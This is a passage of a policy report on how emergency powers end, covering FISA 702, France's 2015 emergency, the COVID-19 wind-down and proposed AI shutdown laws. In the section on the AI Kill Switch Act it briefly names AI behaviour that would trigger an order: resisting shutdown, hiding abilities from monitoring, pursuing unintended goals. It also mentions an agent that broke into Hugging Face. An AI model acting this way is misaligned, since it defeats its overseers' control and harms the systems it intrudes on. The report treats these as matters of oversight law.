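A late ruling can also end an emergency abruptly. Whitmer asked the Michigan Supreme Court for a delay until October 30, but it refused on October 12. In dissent, Justice Richard Bernstein cited her warning that up to 830,000 people might lose unemployment benefits that depended on one of her orders. The restrictions were easier to keep. On October 5, the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services (2020) had announced new rules on masks and gatherings under powers that lawmakers first granted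 after the 1918 influenza pandemic. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the department kept many of the governor's restrictions in place.

### Moving the date

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. They also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search for these without a warrant. Section 702 is one of the best-known American powers with an expiry date, although it isn't an emergency power, and Congress has repeatedly had to decide whether to renew it.

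Congress enacted section 702 in 2008 with a date for its automatic repeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Congress extended the power in 2012 and again in January 2018. In December 2023, with another deadline days away, it used the annual defense bill to move the date to April 19, 2024. It then renewed the power for two years. When that renewal ran out in April 2026, Congress could agree only on a ten-day extension after an overnight standoff. Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*, welcomed this as more time to win a warrant requirement. Another short extension moved the date to June 12.

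This time Congress missed the deadline. A procedural vote on an extension failed in the Senate on June 5, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). Six days later the House failed to pass a short extension and left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Section 702 lapsed for the first time since Congress created it.

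The deadline gave critics a chance to demand changes, as its supporters would have hoped, but the lapse was due in large part to an unrelated dispute. Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Some members of Congress had objected for years to warrantless searches, but those objections alone had never been enough to make the power lapse.

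The surveillance did not stop either. A special court approves the program's procedures for up to a year at a time, and a transition clause in the 2008 law keeps those approvals in force until they expire, even if the law lapses first. The court had issued new ones on March 17, 2026, so the agencies can keep collecting until March 2027, nine months after the law lapsed. Companies must still cooperate. When an earlier surveillance law lapsed in 2008, Yahoo refused to obey an order issued under it, and the court forced it to comply. Congress later strengthened the transition clause, according to the Brennan Center.

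Michigan Public (2026) quoted Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, who said the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk" but that Congress had been irresponsible to accept any risk. By his account, the clause worked as intended by preventing a political dispute from suddenly cutting off the agencies' access to intelligence. It also removed most of the pressure on Congress, which had still not decided by late November. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community site anoni.net, reports that some members wanted to restore the power through this year's defense bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. Sledge reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to act before the new Congress arrives in January.

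A similar transition clause in an AI law could do much more harm. On the day before the law expired, officials could order a developer to halt training for a year, and then enforce that order for almost a year after the law ended. A safer clause would end every order when the law ends, or within about 30 days, whatever date the order gives. It could include a short exception for measures that are dangerous to lift suddenly, such as security rules for stolen model weights.

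Congress can always move the expiry date, whatever the original law says, because a later law can change an earlier one. Congress could require a public report on how officials had used the powers two months before the deadline, and each chamber could adopt a rule that any extension must be in a separate bill. Either chamber could waive such a rule, as the House did with the timetable for votes on the tariff emergencies. But members would at least have to vote openly to waive it, which is more awkward than accepting an extension inside a defense bill they feel obliged to pass.

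### Whether deadlines lead to real reviews

Section 702 also provides some evidence that a deadline can improve a power without ending it. House Intelligence Committee Democrats count more than 50 reforms in the 2024 renewal. FBI searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The renewal doesn't explain the whole fall, because part of what it did was write into law approval procedures that the FBI had already adopted. The FBI may have adopted them because it knew a vote was coming, but it was also under pressure from a series of embarrassing compliance failures.

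The broadest experience with sunset clauses comes from government agencies in American states. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which would close an agency on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed it. By 1981, 35 other states had followed, but about a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took up a great deal of legislators' time, and most agencies survived them, often with changes to their rules or management. This suggests that deadlines are more likely to change agencies than to close them. The state experience is only a rough guide to emergencies, because a licensing board has staff and clients who will defend it, and few people expect it to be temporary.

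Most evidence on emergency powers comes from individual cases, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a deadline from other causes. An emergency that ended on its expiry date might have ended then anyway. The National Emergencies Act provides more cases, but the president can renew emergencies under it without a vote, so the few that lapsed are weak evidence about deadlines that only a legislature can extend.

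### Making the powers permanent

France had a deadline of that stricter kind. On November 13, 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night. Under a 1955 law, the government can maintain a state of emergency for only 12 days without an act of parliament.

Parliament extended the emergency six times. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. On July 14, 2016, Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month, but that night a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament then extended the emergency for another six months. By the time it ended, on November 1, 2017, police had carried out more than 4,000 searches under emergency powers.

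Two days before France's state of emergency ended, President Emmanuel Macron signed a counterterrorism law that kept milder versions of its main powers. During the emergency, officials could order a search of someone's home without a judge's approval, and the interior minister could confine a suspect at home for up to 12 hours a day. Under the new law, a judge had to approve a search in advance. The minister could still restrict a suspect's movements to a set area, but the area had to be at least as large as a town, and the restrictions could last no more than a year in total. Officials also kept powers to close places of worship and set up security zones around public events.

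These four powers were themselves due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them to July 31, 2021, partly because the pandemic had left little time for debate. A law dated July 30, 2021 then made them permanent. They had begun as a response to the events of one night in 2015, and had lasted through six extensions of the emergency, a temporary statute and an extension of that statute.

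A defender of this outcome can say that the system worked. France still faced a serious terrorist threat in 2017, and a legislature may reasonably conclude that a lasting threat needs more than temporary powers. Parliament debated the bill for months and weakened several of the powers, and the National Assembly passed it at first reading by 415 votes to 127. People affected by the new law could challenge it in court like any other statute. The Wisconsin majority argued much the same when it held that the legislature, rather than the governor, should set policy in a long crisis. Critics of endless emergencies who want lawmakers to take responsibility can't object every time lawmakers do so and choose strict rules.

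This is a good argument, and it probably justifies some of what France did, especially the new role for judges. Its weakness is that the emergency affected the debate. Macron's government had tied the end of the emergency to the new law, so a vote against the law could look like a vote for either a longer emergency or no protection at all. After two years of searches without a judge's approval, requiring that approval made the bill look moderate. Many members might have judged the same bill more harshly in October 2015.

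An open debate therefore needs a fair comparison with the law before the emergency. An AI statute could require the government to list each emergency power it wants to keep, show how often officials used it and what it achieved, and explain why the older law was not enough. The legislature could then vote on each power separately. A duty to report serious security incidents might pass that test easily, and it would be strange to drop it just because it began in an emergency. A power to halt any training run would need much stronger evidence. A government might not have that evidence if it had used the power once and could not tell what would have happened otherwise.

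Lawmakers could also set an end date for the emergency that doesn't depend on when the permanent law passes. The government would lose some bargaining power, because members could reject a bad bill without prolonging the emergency. If the bill is merely late, there could be a gap in protection. A short extension of only the most important orders would cover that gap better than continuing the whole emergency.

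### Switching to another statute

An expiry date may matter little when several laws allow similar measures, as President Trump's tariffs showed in 2026. In February, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Learning Resources* ended his IEEPA tariffs, and the government had to refund importers. Trump replaced the tariffs with a 10% tariff on imports from around the world under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which Congress wrote for serious balance-of-payments problems.

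Tariffs under Section 122 lapse after 150 days unless Congress extends them, so these were due to end on July 24. A week before that date, Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, reported that Congress was unlikely to extend them with the midterm elections approaching and voters unhappy about prices. Both chambers had already passed resolutions against some of the tariff emergencies.

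On July 23, the administration announced new tariffs on 60 countries under section 301 of the same 1974 law, which didn't require Congress to act, on the ground that those countries had not done enough about forced labor (Datoc, 2026, *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws*). Bloomberg's *Trump extends 10% tariff baseline in broad use of trade powers* (2026) described this as extending the 10% baseline for most major trading partners. The 150-day limit had worked as Congress wrote it, but many importers kept paying a similar tax.

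Trump's official reason for his tariffs changed each time he used a different statute. In 2025 he justified worldwide tariffs as a response to an emergency over trade deficits. He based the next set on the balance of payments and the one after that on forced labor in dozens of countries. The forced-labor tariffs began on the day the previous set was running out, and it is hard to believe that the timing was a coincidence.

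The switch still had some value. Section 301 applies only when officials find that a country's trade practices are unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory, so the administration had to investigate and give reasons that a court can examine. IEEPA had required no finding about each country's conduct. A move from emergency powers to a law with more demanding procedures is partly what a deadline should encourage, provided that officials take those procedures seriously.

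An AI restriction could quickly move from one statute to another. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June without any declared emergency, so if an emergency order expired on a Monday, the department could impose a license requirement on Tuesday. The developer would be no better off, and the new requirement might have no end date.

To prevent this, Congress would have to apply the time limit to the restriction as well as the emergency. After an order expired, no agency could impose substantially the same restriction on the same developer, for the same reasons, under another law unless Congress approved. The rule would have to name the export control law, because that is the most obvious substitute. It could make an exception for an agency that had published its evidence and taken public comments, so that agencies would still have a reason to use ordinary procedures.

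Such a rule could easily be too broad. A model might pose one danger at home and another if a foreign military obtained it, and an expired order about the first danger should not prevent a license requirement for the second. Officials might also find new evidence a week after the old order ended. They would need a way to act on it quickly, and a judge would then have to decide whether it was really new.

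## How the COVID-19 emergencies ended in 2023

On January 30, 2023, the Biden administration announced that it would end the two main COVID-19 emergencies on May 11. American emergencies rarely end on a date announced in advance, so this one is a useful example of a wind-down, the planned return from emergency rules to ordinary ones. Parts of the wind-down are still unfinished in December 2026 because several measures from 2020 had their own legal basis and outlasted both emergencies.

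### Several emergencies at once

The secretary of health and human services made the first declaration on January 31, 2020. Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act lets the secretary declare a public health emergency over a disease, which frees up money and lets officials waive many rules for hospitals and insurers. The emergency ends after 90 days, or sooner if the secretary declares that it no longer exists. The secretary can renew it any number of times "on the basis of the same or additional facts", and has to notify Congress within 48 hours but does not need a vote of Congress.

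Six weeks later, President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 under the National Emergencies Act. He also issued disaster declarations under the Stafford Act, the law that authorizes federal aid to states after hurricanes and floods.

The health secretary made two more kinds of declaration under other laws. One allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize tests, masks, drugs and vaccines that it had not fully approved. The other, under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, protected manufacturers and health workers from most lawsuits over those products.

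| Declaration | Start | Renewal rule | End | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency (section 319) | January 31, 2020 | 90 days, renewable by the health secretary | May 11, 2023 | Health secretary, by letting it expire |
| National emergency | March 13, 2020 | One year, renewable by the president | April 10, 2023 | Congress, with the president's signature |
| Disaster declarations (Stafford Act) | March 2020 | No fixed period | May 11, 2023 (end of the period eligible for aid) | Federal Emergency Management Agency |
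| Emergency use of medical devices (three declarations) | February 4, March 2 and March 24, 2020 | None needed; they last until the health secretary ends them | December 26, 2026 | Health secretary |
| Emergency use of drugs and vaccines | March 27, 2020 | None needed; it lasts until the health secretary ends it | June 29, 2027 | Health secretary |
| Liability protection (PREP Act) | March 2020 | The health secretary sets the end date and can move it | December 31, 2029, unless the secretary changes it | Still in force |

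Even specialists found it hard to tell what would stop when each declaration ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Terminating the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) PHE and NEA Declarations* (2023) said congressional offices might have to check individual waivers and programs one by one. During the pandemic, Congress had passed laws that lasted as long as one emergency or the other. Some food aid and telecommunications measures depended on the public health emergency, for example, while some banking and criminal justice measures depended on the national emergency. Other measures depended on available funding or on how an agency interpreted its own powers.

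Health secretaries renewed this emergency 13 times, so it lasted more than three years even though each declaration was limited to 90 days, compared with one year for national emergencies. The secretary decided on each renewal, and the law did not require any new facts. In 2021, the Wisconsin Supreme Court barred Governor Evers from a very similar practice, but Wisconsin law gave the power to extend an emergency to the legislature, whereas section 319 gives it to the secretary.

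In September 2022 President Biden told the television program *60 Minutes* that "the pandemic is over", as My News Buffet recalled when the national emergency ended. His statement had no legal effect, and his health secretary, Xavier Becerra, renewed the public health emergency the next month and twice more after that.

### The plan to end both on May 11

The administration had promised at least 60 days' notice before it ended the public health emergency, which lasted 90 days at a time unless renewed. If the secretary meant to let it expire at the end of a 90-day period, he therefore had to say so within the first 30 days. Hospitals that heard nothing by then could expect another renewal.

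The January announcement gave 101 days' notice. It appeared in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2023), which opposed two Republican measures in the House: a bill to end the public health emergency immediately and a joint resolution to end the national emergency. Without a renewal, the national emergency would have expired on March 1 and the public health emergency on April 11. The National Emergencies Act does not provide for renewals shorter than a year, so Biden renewed the national emergency for another year in February, although he planned to end it in May. Becerra renewed the public health emergency early, on February 9, so that it would expire on the chosen date.

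The administration said that an abrupt end would cause "wide-ranging chaos and uncertainty" in health care. Hospitals and nursing homes would have no time to retrain staff or change their billing, and patients who saw doctors by video could lose access to care and medication. States might lose billions of dollars for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The bill would also have ended a policy of expelling migrants at the Mexican border before officials had a replacement ready.

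By 2023 the two declarations imposed no mask rules, vaccine mandates or limits on schools and businesses. They mainly supplied money and relaxed rules, which gave many people who depended on them a reason to want them to continue. An AI emergency that restricted developers would have opponents from the start, but some companies could also come to depend on it. If officials let power companies install AI security tools without the usual approvals, or protected developers from lawsuits when they shared information about an attack, the power companies or developers might ask the government to renew an emergency that was otherwise over.

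### Congress ends one emergency a month early

On January 31, the House passed the bill to end the public health emergency, and the next day it passed the joint resolution to end the national emergency. The bill never became law, but the Senate passed the resolution 68 to 23 on March 29, according to Health Law Weekly's *Congress Passes Measure to End COVID-19 National Emergency* (2023). The Senate had also voted 62 to 36 to end the national emergency the previous November, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Biden signs bill terminating COVID emergency*, but that attempt went no further.

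Biden still opposed the resolution, but he told Congress he would not veto it. The Washington Times (2023) reported that House Democrats felt misled, because most of them had voted against it believing he opposed it. Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, responded that the Senate had acted close to the date the White House had already chosen.

He signed it on April 10, and the national emergency ended that day. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118–3* (2023) is a single sentence with no delay, transition period or list of measures to keep. AAMC, the association of American medical colleges, pointed out that the resolution left the public health emergency alone. That is partly why Congress could be so brief, since most of the disruption the administration had warned about in January would have come from ending that emergency. The bill to end it immediately was riskier than the resolution,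 and it stalled in the Senate.

The vote brought the end forward by 31 days, which suggests that Congress can hurry up an administration that has already announced a date.

### Medicaid and the 25 million people who lost coverage

The largest measured consequence of the wind-down was in Medicaid. States normally check periodically whether enrollees still qualify, and remove those who don't or who fail to return the forms. During the pandemic, the federal government paid states extra to keep everyone enrolled, so enrollment in Medicaid and CHIP, the related program for children, grew from 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in April 2023.

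At first, this protection was due to end with the public health emergency. That gave officials a strong reason to keep renewing the emergency even after the disease became less dangerous, because millions of people could have started losing their insurance once it expired. In December 2022 Congress separated the Medicaid rules from the emergency, allowing states to resume removing people in April 2023 whether or not the emergency was still in force. The White House's warning in January that an abrupt end could put tens of millions of people's insurance at risk looks overstated, because Congress had already removed most of that risk.

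States then had to review everyone enrolled in Medicaid. Tolbert and Corallo (2024), in *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, found that by the middle of 2024 states had removed more than 25 million people and renewed coverage for more than 56 million. States made 69% of the removals for procedural reasons, such as a missing form, without establishing that the person no longer qualified. The administration had expected about 15 million people to lose coverage, nearly half of them for procedural reasons.

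The 25 million removals of 2023 and 2024 averaged about 1.7 million a month, which is faster than normal but not by a huge margin. Before the pandemic, Medicaid lost 1 million to 1.5 million people a month, including many who still qualified, Larry Levitt of KFF, a health policy research group, told Fortune (2024). Many people also came back or joined for the first time, so enrollment fell by only about 13 million between the start of the reviews and May 2024, when it was still about 10 million higher than before the pandemic.

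Not everyone who lost Medicaid became uninsured, since some people could get insurance from an employer. In national surveys, the overall uninsured rate was the same in 2023 as in 2022, although the rate for children rose. Those surveys can't settle the question, because states were only partway through their reviews in 2023. KFF's later *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker* doesn't settle it either. It shows enrollment in July 2026 just 2% above February 2020, with 1.1 million fewer children enrolled, but changes that late may have little to do with the end of the pandemic rules.

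The results also depended heavily on how each state managed the reviews. The same federal decision had very different effects in different states, even with months to prepare. Montana removed 57% of the people whose eligibility it checked, and Texas more than half, while North Carolina, Maine, Oregon, California and Connecticut each removed fewer than 20%. North Carolina completed at least 90% of renewals automatically using data it already held, so most people did not have to fill in a form. Texas completed 11% or less this way. Automation does not fully explain the gap, because North Carolina was also expanding Medicaid to more adults at the time, and Pennsylvania automated as few renewals as Texas without removing half its enrollees.

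In December 2022, Congress gave the Medicaid rules their own dates, so the administration could end the emergency without also deciding the future of the insurance program. Congress could do something similar for any service or protection that people come to rely on during an AI emergency. It would be better to do this early, because until then officials can defend each renewal by pointing to the harm that ending the emergency would cause, regardless of whether the original danger remains.

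### Video appointments that became semi-permanent

Before 2020, Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, paid for video appointments only under strict limits on where patients lived and where they took the call. Officials lifted those limits during the pandemic, and patients and doctors liked the change. Congress extended the looser rules beyond May 2023 in separate legislation, so the sudden loss of access the White House had warned about did not happen that spring.

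But Congress never decided what the permanent rules should be. It repeatedly extended the temporary ones, often for short periods and in spending bills, so their renewal became tied up in disputes about other things. Medical Economics' *What changed in Medicare telehealth under the 2026 spending bill* (2026) describes a year of temporary extensions and a government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025. The rules then expired on January 30, 2026. Four days later Trump signed a law that restored them retroactively and extended them through December 31, 2027, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*.

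A majority of each chamber, 71 senators and 219 representatives, has signed on to a bill to make the rules permanent, according to *Congress Extends Telehealth Flexibilities Through 2027* from AADSM, an association of dentists who treat sleep disorders. One possible reason it hasn't passed is that a two-year extension looks much cheaper in budget estimates than a permanent change. Another is that Congress has always been able to extend the rules instead, so nobody has had to settle the details.

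Congress mostly responded to the telehealth deadlines by setting new ones instead of conducting a real review. This was less harmful than an endless emergency would have been, because Congress voted on each extension and the rules gave no official unusual power over anyone. Still, clinics had to plan around rules that could expire within months, and an AI developer working under a series of short extensions would have the same problem.

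### The border policy that ended with the health emergency

In March 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued an order that let immigration officers quickly expel migrants to limit the spread of COVID-19. People called the policy Title 42, after the part of federal law that contains the power. The CDC could use that power without a public health emergency, but the version of the order in force in 2023 was to last until the public health emergency expired or the CDC ended the order, whichever came first.

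The Biden administration had already tried to end the expulsions, but orders from the Supreme Court and a federal court in Louisiana kept them in place. The expulsion order expired with the public health emergency on May 11, so the administration did not need to win the case to end the expulsions.

As with Medicaid, the link gave the administration a reason to prolong the emergency. In January it argued that the House bill would lift the expulsions immediately and bring thousands more migrants a day into the country before officials were ready. That concern may have been sensible, but it was about border staffing, not the disease the emergency existed to deal with.

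The Title 42 case is also a warning for anyone drafting an AI order. If an order has no end date of its own and lasts as long as a declaration, officials can't easily end one without the other. Suppose a court kept a license requirement for AI models in force after the government wanted to drop it. If the requirement lasted as long as an AI emergency, the government might have to choose between keeping a bad rule and ending the emergency, which would also end every other emergency power it still needed.

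### A date without a health threshold

The January statement gave a date and explained why ending the emergency earlier would be harmful, but it did not name a level of deaths, infections or hospital admissions that would show the emergency was over. Section 319 does not require exit criteria like these. If the health department had a threshold in mind, the public explanation for choosing May 11 did not include it.

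There is a reasonable case for not having set a threshold in advance. In 2020 officials would probably have written any threshold in terms of infections, but by 2023 the same number of infections meant fewer severe cases. The World Health Organization's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2023) noted that infection with the Omicron variants led to severe disease less often than infection with earlier variants had. A government that had promised to keep the emergency until infections fell to a fixed level might have kept it far too long.

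That is a reason to revise a threshold publicly when the facts change, and perhaps to use several measures instead of one, but it is a weak reason to have no threshold at all. Without a stated test, nobody outside the government could tell whether the later renewals were due to the danger of the virus, the state of the Medicaid rolls or the situation at the border. Any of these could have been a good reason for a delay, but only the danger of the virus was a reason to say there was still a health emergency.

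Because the end date did not depend on a measurement, the administration could announce it 101 days ahead, and hospitals could plan around it. The risk was that a more dangerous variant might appear in March or April. Becerra could then have renewed the emergency before it expired, but that would have disrupted everyone's preparations.

### The World Health Organization's decision

On the day the White House announced its plan, the WHO said its own COVID-19 emergency would continue. It had declared a "public health emergency of international concern" in January 2020 under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, decides when such an emergency begins and ends, after taking advice from a committee of outside experts.

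The WHO's review cycle was about as short as the American one. According to ASIL Insights (2024), a publication of the American Society of International Law, the director-general's temporary recommendations to governments expire after three months unless he renews them. The committee met 15 times between January 2020 and May 2023, and the WHO published an account of its reasoning. When Becerra renewed the American emergency, he had to consult public health officials as he saw fit, but section 319 did not require him to consult an independent committee or publish its advice.

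The committee held its second-to-last meeting on January 27, 2023. Members heard that countries had reported more than 170,000 deaths in the previous eight weeks. They thought the pandemic was probably at a "transition point", but before the emergency ended, they wanted the WHO to suggest other ways to keep countries' attention on the disease and to find out whether ending the emergency would affect the approval of vaccines, tests and treatments. They also encouraged the WHO to speed up plans to track COVID-19 through the existing global system for influenza.

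When the committee met again on May 4, WHO staff reported on this work. Vaccines and tests with a WHO emergency listing would remain available, and most COVID-19 treatments were older drugs that regulators had already approved for other diseases. The committee then advised that it was time to move to long-term management. Tedros agreed and ended the emergency on May 5, six days before the American one ended.

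The WHO (2023) gave health reasons for the decision. Deaths, hospital admissions and intensive care cases were falling, and most people had some immunity from vaccination or infection. The variants then circulating did not seem to cause more severe disease. The committee assessed the situation against the three conditions for declaring an international emergency: whether COVID-19 was still an extraordinary event, whether its spread put other countries at risk, and whether it might need a coordinated international response.

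The first condition seems to have mattered most. The WHO still rated the global risk as high, and the committee expected the virus to keep spreading and changing. But the committee said that after three years the virus was no longer "an unusual or unexpected event". On this view, an emergency can end while the danger is still serious, if the danger has become familiar enough for ordinary institutions to manage. The same reasoning could apply to AI-assisted hacking, which is unlikely to disappear. It would not suit a model that its developer could no longer control, because the model would not become safer as people got used to it.

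The WHO had no numerical threshold either. Its three conditions were so general that two committees could easily have reached different conclusions from the same data. Tedros told the May meeting that countries were reporting much less to the WHO than before, so part of the apparent fall in deaths and admissions may have come from weaker reporting. The committee knew about this problem and accepted the remaining uncertainty. Its reasons were public, though, so other experts could dispute them.

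The WHO's declaration had far less legal force than the American ones, so the comparison with the United States is not entirely fair. Governments could ignore the recommendations that came with it, and no one's health insurance or border policy depended on it, so the committee could concentrate mostly on the disease. An American committee with the same members might have hesitated in January 2023 if ending the emergency had meant cutting off hospital funding the next day.

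The WHO also replaced its emergency advice with milder "standing recommendations", which are meant for long-term health risks. Tedros issued them on August 9, 2023, about three months after the emergency ended. The treaty sets no limit on how long such recommendations last, but he gave them an end date. He has since extended them twice, and the WHO's *Extension of the standing recommendations for COVID-19* (2026) keeps them in effect until April 30, 2027. The recommendations are that countries keep tracking the disease, reporting data and offering vaccines, and that they avoid new travel restrictions.

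### What is still in force in December 2026

The American declarations on medical products lasted much longer than the emergencies. The FDA's power to authorize a product for emergency use does not depend on section 319, and the declarations it relied on had no expiry date. Some authorizations ended before the declarations did. In August 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, announced that the FDA had withdrawn the emergency authorizations for COVID-19 vaccines and had approved the updated versions for a narrower group of people, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA ends emergency COVID authorisations, issues narrow approvals*.

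On June 29, 2026, more than three years after the public health emergency ended, Kennedy decided that the circumstances behind the emergency use declarations no longer existed. He gave makers of medical devices 180 days' notice, so their declarations end on December 26, 2026. The declaration on drugs and biological products ends on June 29, 2027, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, reported that Kennedy wanted to reinforce public confidence that "emergency authorities are temporary and targeted".

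According to a Federal Register notice, the law requires the secretary to give reasonable advance notice before ending one of these declarations. The 60 days' notice in 2023, by contrast, rested on a promise that a later secretary could have dropped.

Under the policy in the FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026), the agency generally does not intend to object to continued sales of a test or ventilator while it reviews the manufacturer's application for ordinary approval, provided it accepted that application for review before the deadline. A manufacturer that hasn't applied loses its emergency authorization on the day the declaration ends. This gives manufacturers a good reason to apply early, and hospitals don't lose useful products because of a backlog at the agency. A similar rule could help if an AI emergency had allowed some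 systems into use before a regulator finished checking them.

Liability protection under the PREP Act declaration will last longer still. Written Description (2022), a law blog, gave the declaration's end date as October 1, 2024. The Department of Health and Human Services has since extended the protection until December 31, 2029, through its *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024). It did so because COVID-19 remained a "credible risk of a future public health emergency", according to Health Law Weekly's *HHS Extends PREP Act Immunity for COVID Vaccines Through 2029* (2024). The PREP Act accepts a future risk as grounds for a declaration, so the protection could continue for as long as a secretary thought the disease might cause another emergency, and it would be hard to show that a virus, or an AI system, could never cause one.

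A few relaxed rules for hospitals also remain. The February 2026 spending law that extended video appointments also lets hospitals keep treating some patients at home until September 30, 2030, according to Baker Donelson's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended for Several More Years*. That is more than ten years after the first COVID-19 declaration.

The same department has since set a much shorter limit. In May 2026, after an outbreak of Andes virus on a cruise ship, Kennedy declared liability protection for experimental treatments. HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026) limits the protection to people who may have been exposed on the ship and their close contacts, and ends it on July 18, with one more month for manufacturers to take back unused products. Symptoms usually appear within 42 days of exposure, and the American passengers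 had returned home by May 11, so the July date left several weeks after symptoms would usually have appeared. Officials could be this precise because they knew roughly who had been exposed and how long the illness takes to appear. They would rarely know as much about a stolen AI model, but they could still set a short first period and decide at the start how long people would have to adjust when it ended.

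## What current AI emergency bills say about ending

In 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed several laws that would let a government shut down an AI system or pause AI development. The proposals describe in some detail how a restriction would begin, but in much less detail how it would end.

A law can provide for the end of an emergency order in several ways. It can set an expiry date, specify who must renew the order, or require a vote in the legislature. It can also let the company appeal, require officials to lift the order at some point, or set out what the company must do to get its system back. A law probably doesn't need all six, but without any of them, the officials who gave the order decide alone when it ends.

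### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on July 23. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The sponsors also cited the June restrictions on Anthropic, complaining in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down the company's models.

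The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The secretary of homeland security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could issue an emergency order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. An incident would count if an AI system's unintended behavior killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. Even without any actual harm, an incident would count if something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, if the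 system hid its abilities or actions from monitoring, or if it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

An order would have to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could range from suspending particular accounts to a full shutdown, and a company that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The sponsor's text is dated July 13. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the version introduced ten days later, which has the same thresholds and penalties. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise it would lapse, and he could reintroduce it from a stronger position, because House Democrats will hold the majority and have elected him to their fourth-ranking post.

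### When a shutdown order would end

H.R. 9917 sets no expiry date for an emergency order, so a shutdown would continue without renewal until the department decided to lift it. The bill does not require the department to lift an order once the company has fixed the problem, and it does not define what would count as a fix.

The condition for giving an order makes this worse. The secretary has to find that an incident "has occurred", and that finding will stay true whatever the company does afterwards, so no later event removes the legal basis for the shutdown. If the bill instead required a continuing danger, the case for an order would weaken as the company made repairs.

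A company could challenge an order only early on. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order, but only within 60 days.

If the department shut down a model on March 1, the company would have to petition by March 3. The department would have until March 8 to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would have until April 30 to go to court. If its engineers finished a tested repair on May 10, every deadline in the bill would have passed. The company could still write to the department, and perhaps sue if the department ignored it, but a judge would have little to enforce because the bill creates no duty to lift the order.

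The 48-hour limit would be especially hard to use well. Two days after an AI system has done something unexpected, its developer may not know why. The developer could argue that the secretary had the facts wrong, but could rarely show that the danger was over. Anthropic needed 18 days in June to get its models back, even though it already knew what the reported flaw was.

Congress would receive a report on each order, covering the secretary's findings, the actions ordered and the company involved. The report would not have to estimate how long the order would last, and the bill does not require a second report if the order is still in force six months later. The bill gives Congress no vote on an order. Because the power does not depend on a declared national emergency, Congress could not use the termination procedure in the National Emergencies Act, and the approval requirement in the ARTICLE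 ONE Act would not apply. Congress could end an order only by passing a new law, which the president could veto.

Some parts of the bill would make it easier to return a system to service. A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the records of how it was running), so that it could restore the model and study the evidence. The department must also consider lesser steps before a shutdown, such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. Officials could use the same steps in reverse to bring a model back gradually. It might return with one capability disabled, or for a small group of users, as Mythos 5 did in June.

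A company might also argue that an order that was proportionate in March was no longer proportionate in May. That reading is reasonable, but it would succeed only if the secretary accepted it or a judge read a continuing duty into language about the original order.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an order should continue, because the bill exempts nonpublic information submitted by companies from freedom of information laws. The exemption protects trade secrets and keeps attackers from learning about weaknesses, but customers and independent experts might never see evidence of whether a problem was fixed.

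### The rule for chemical plants

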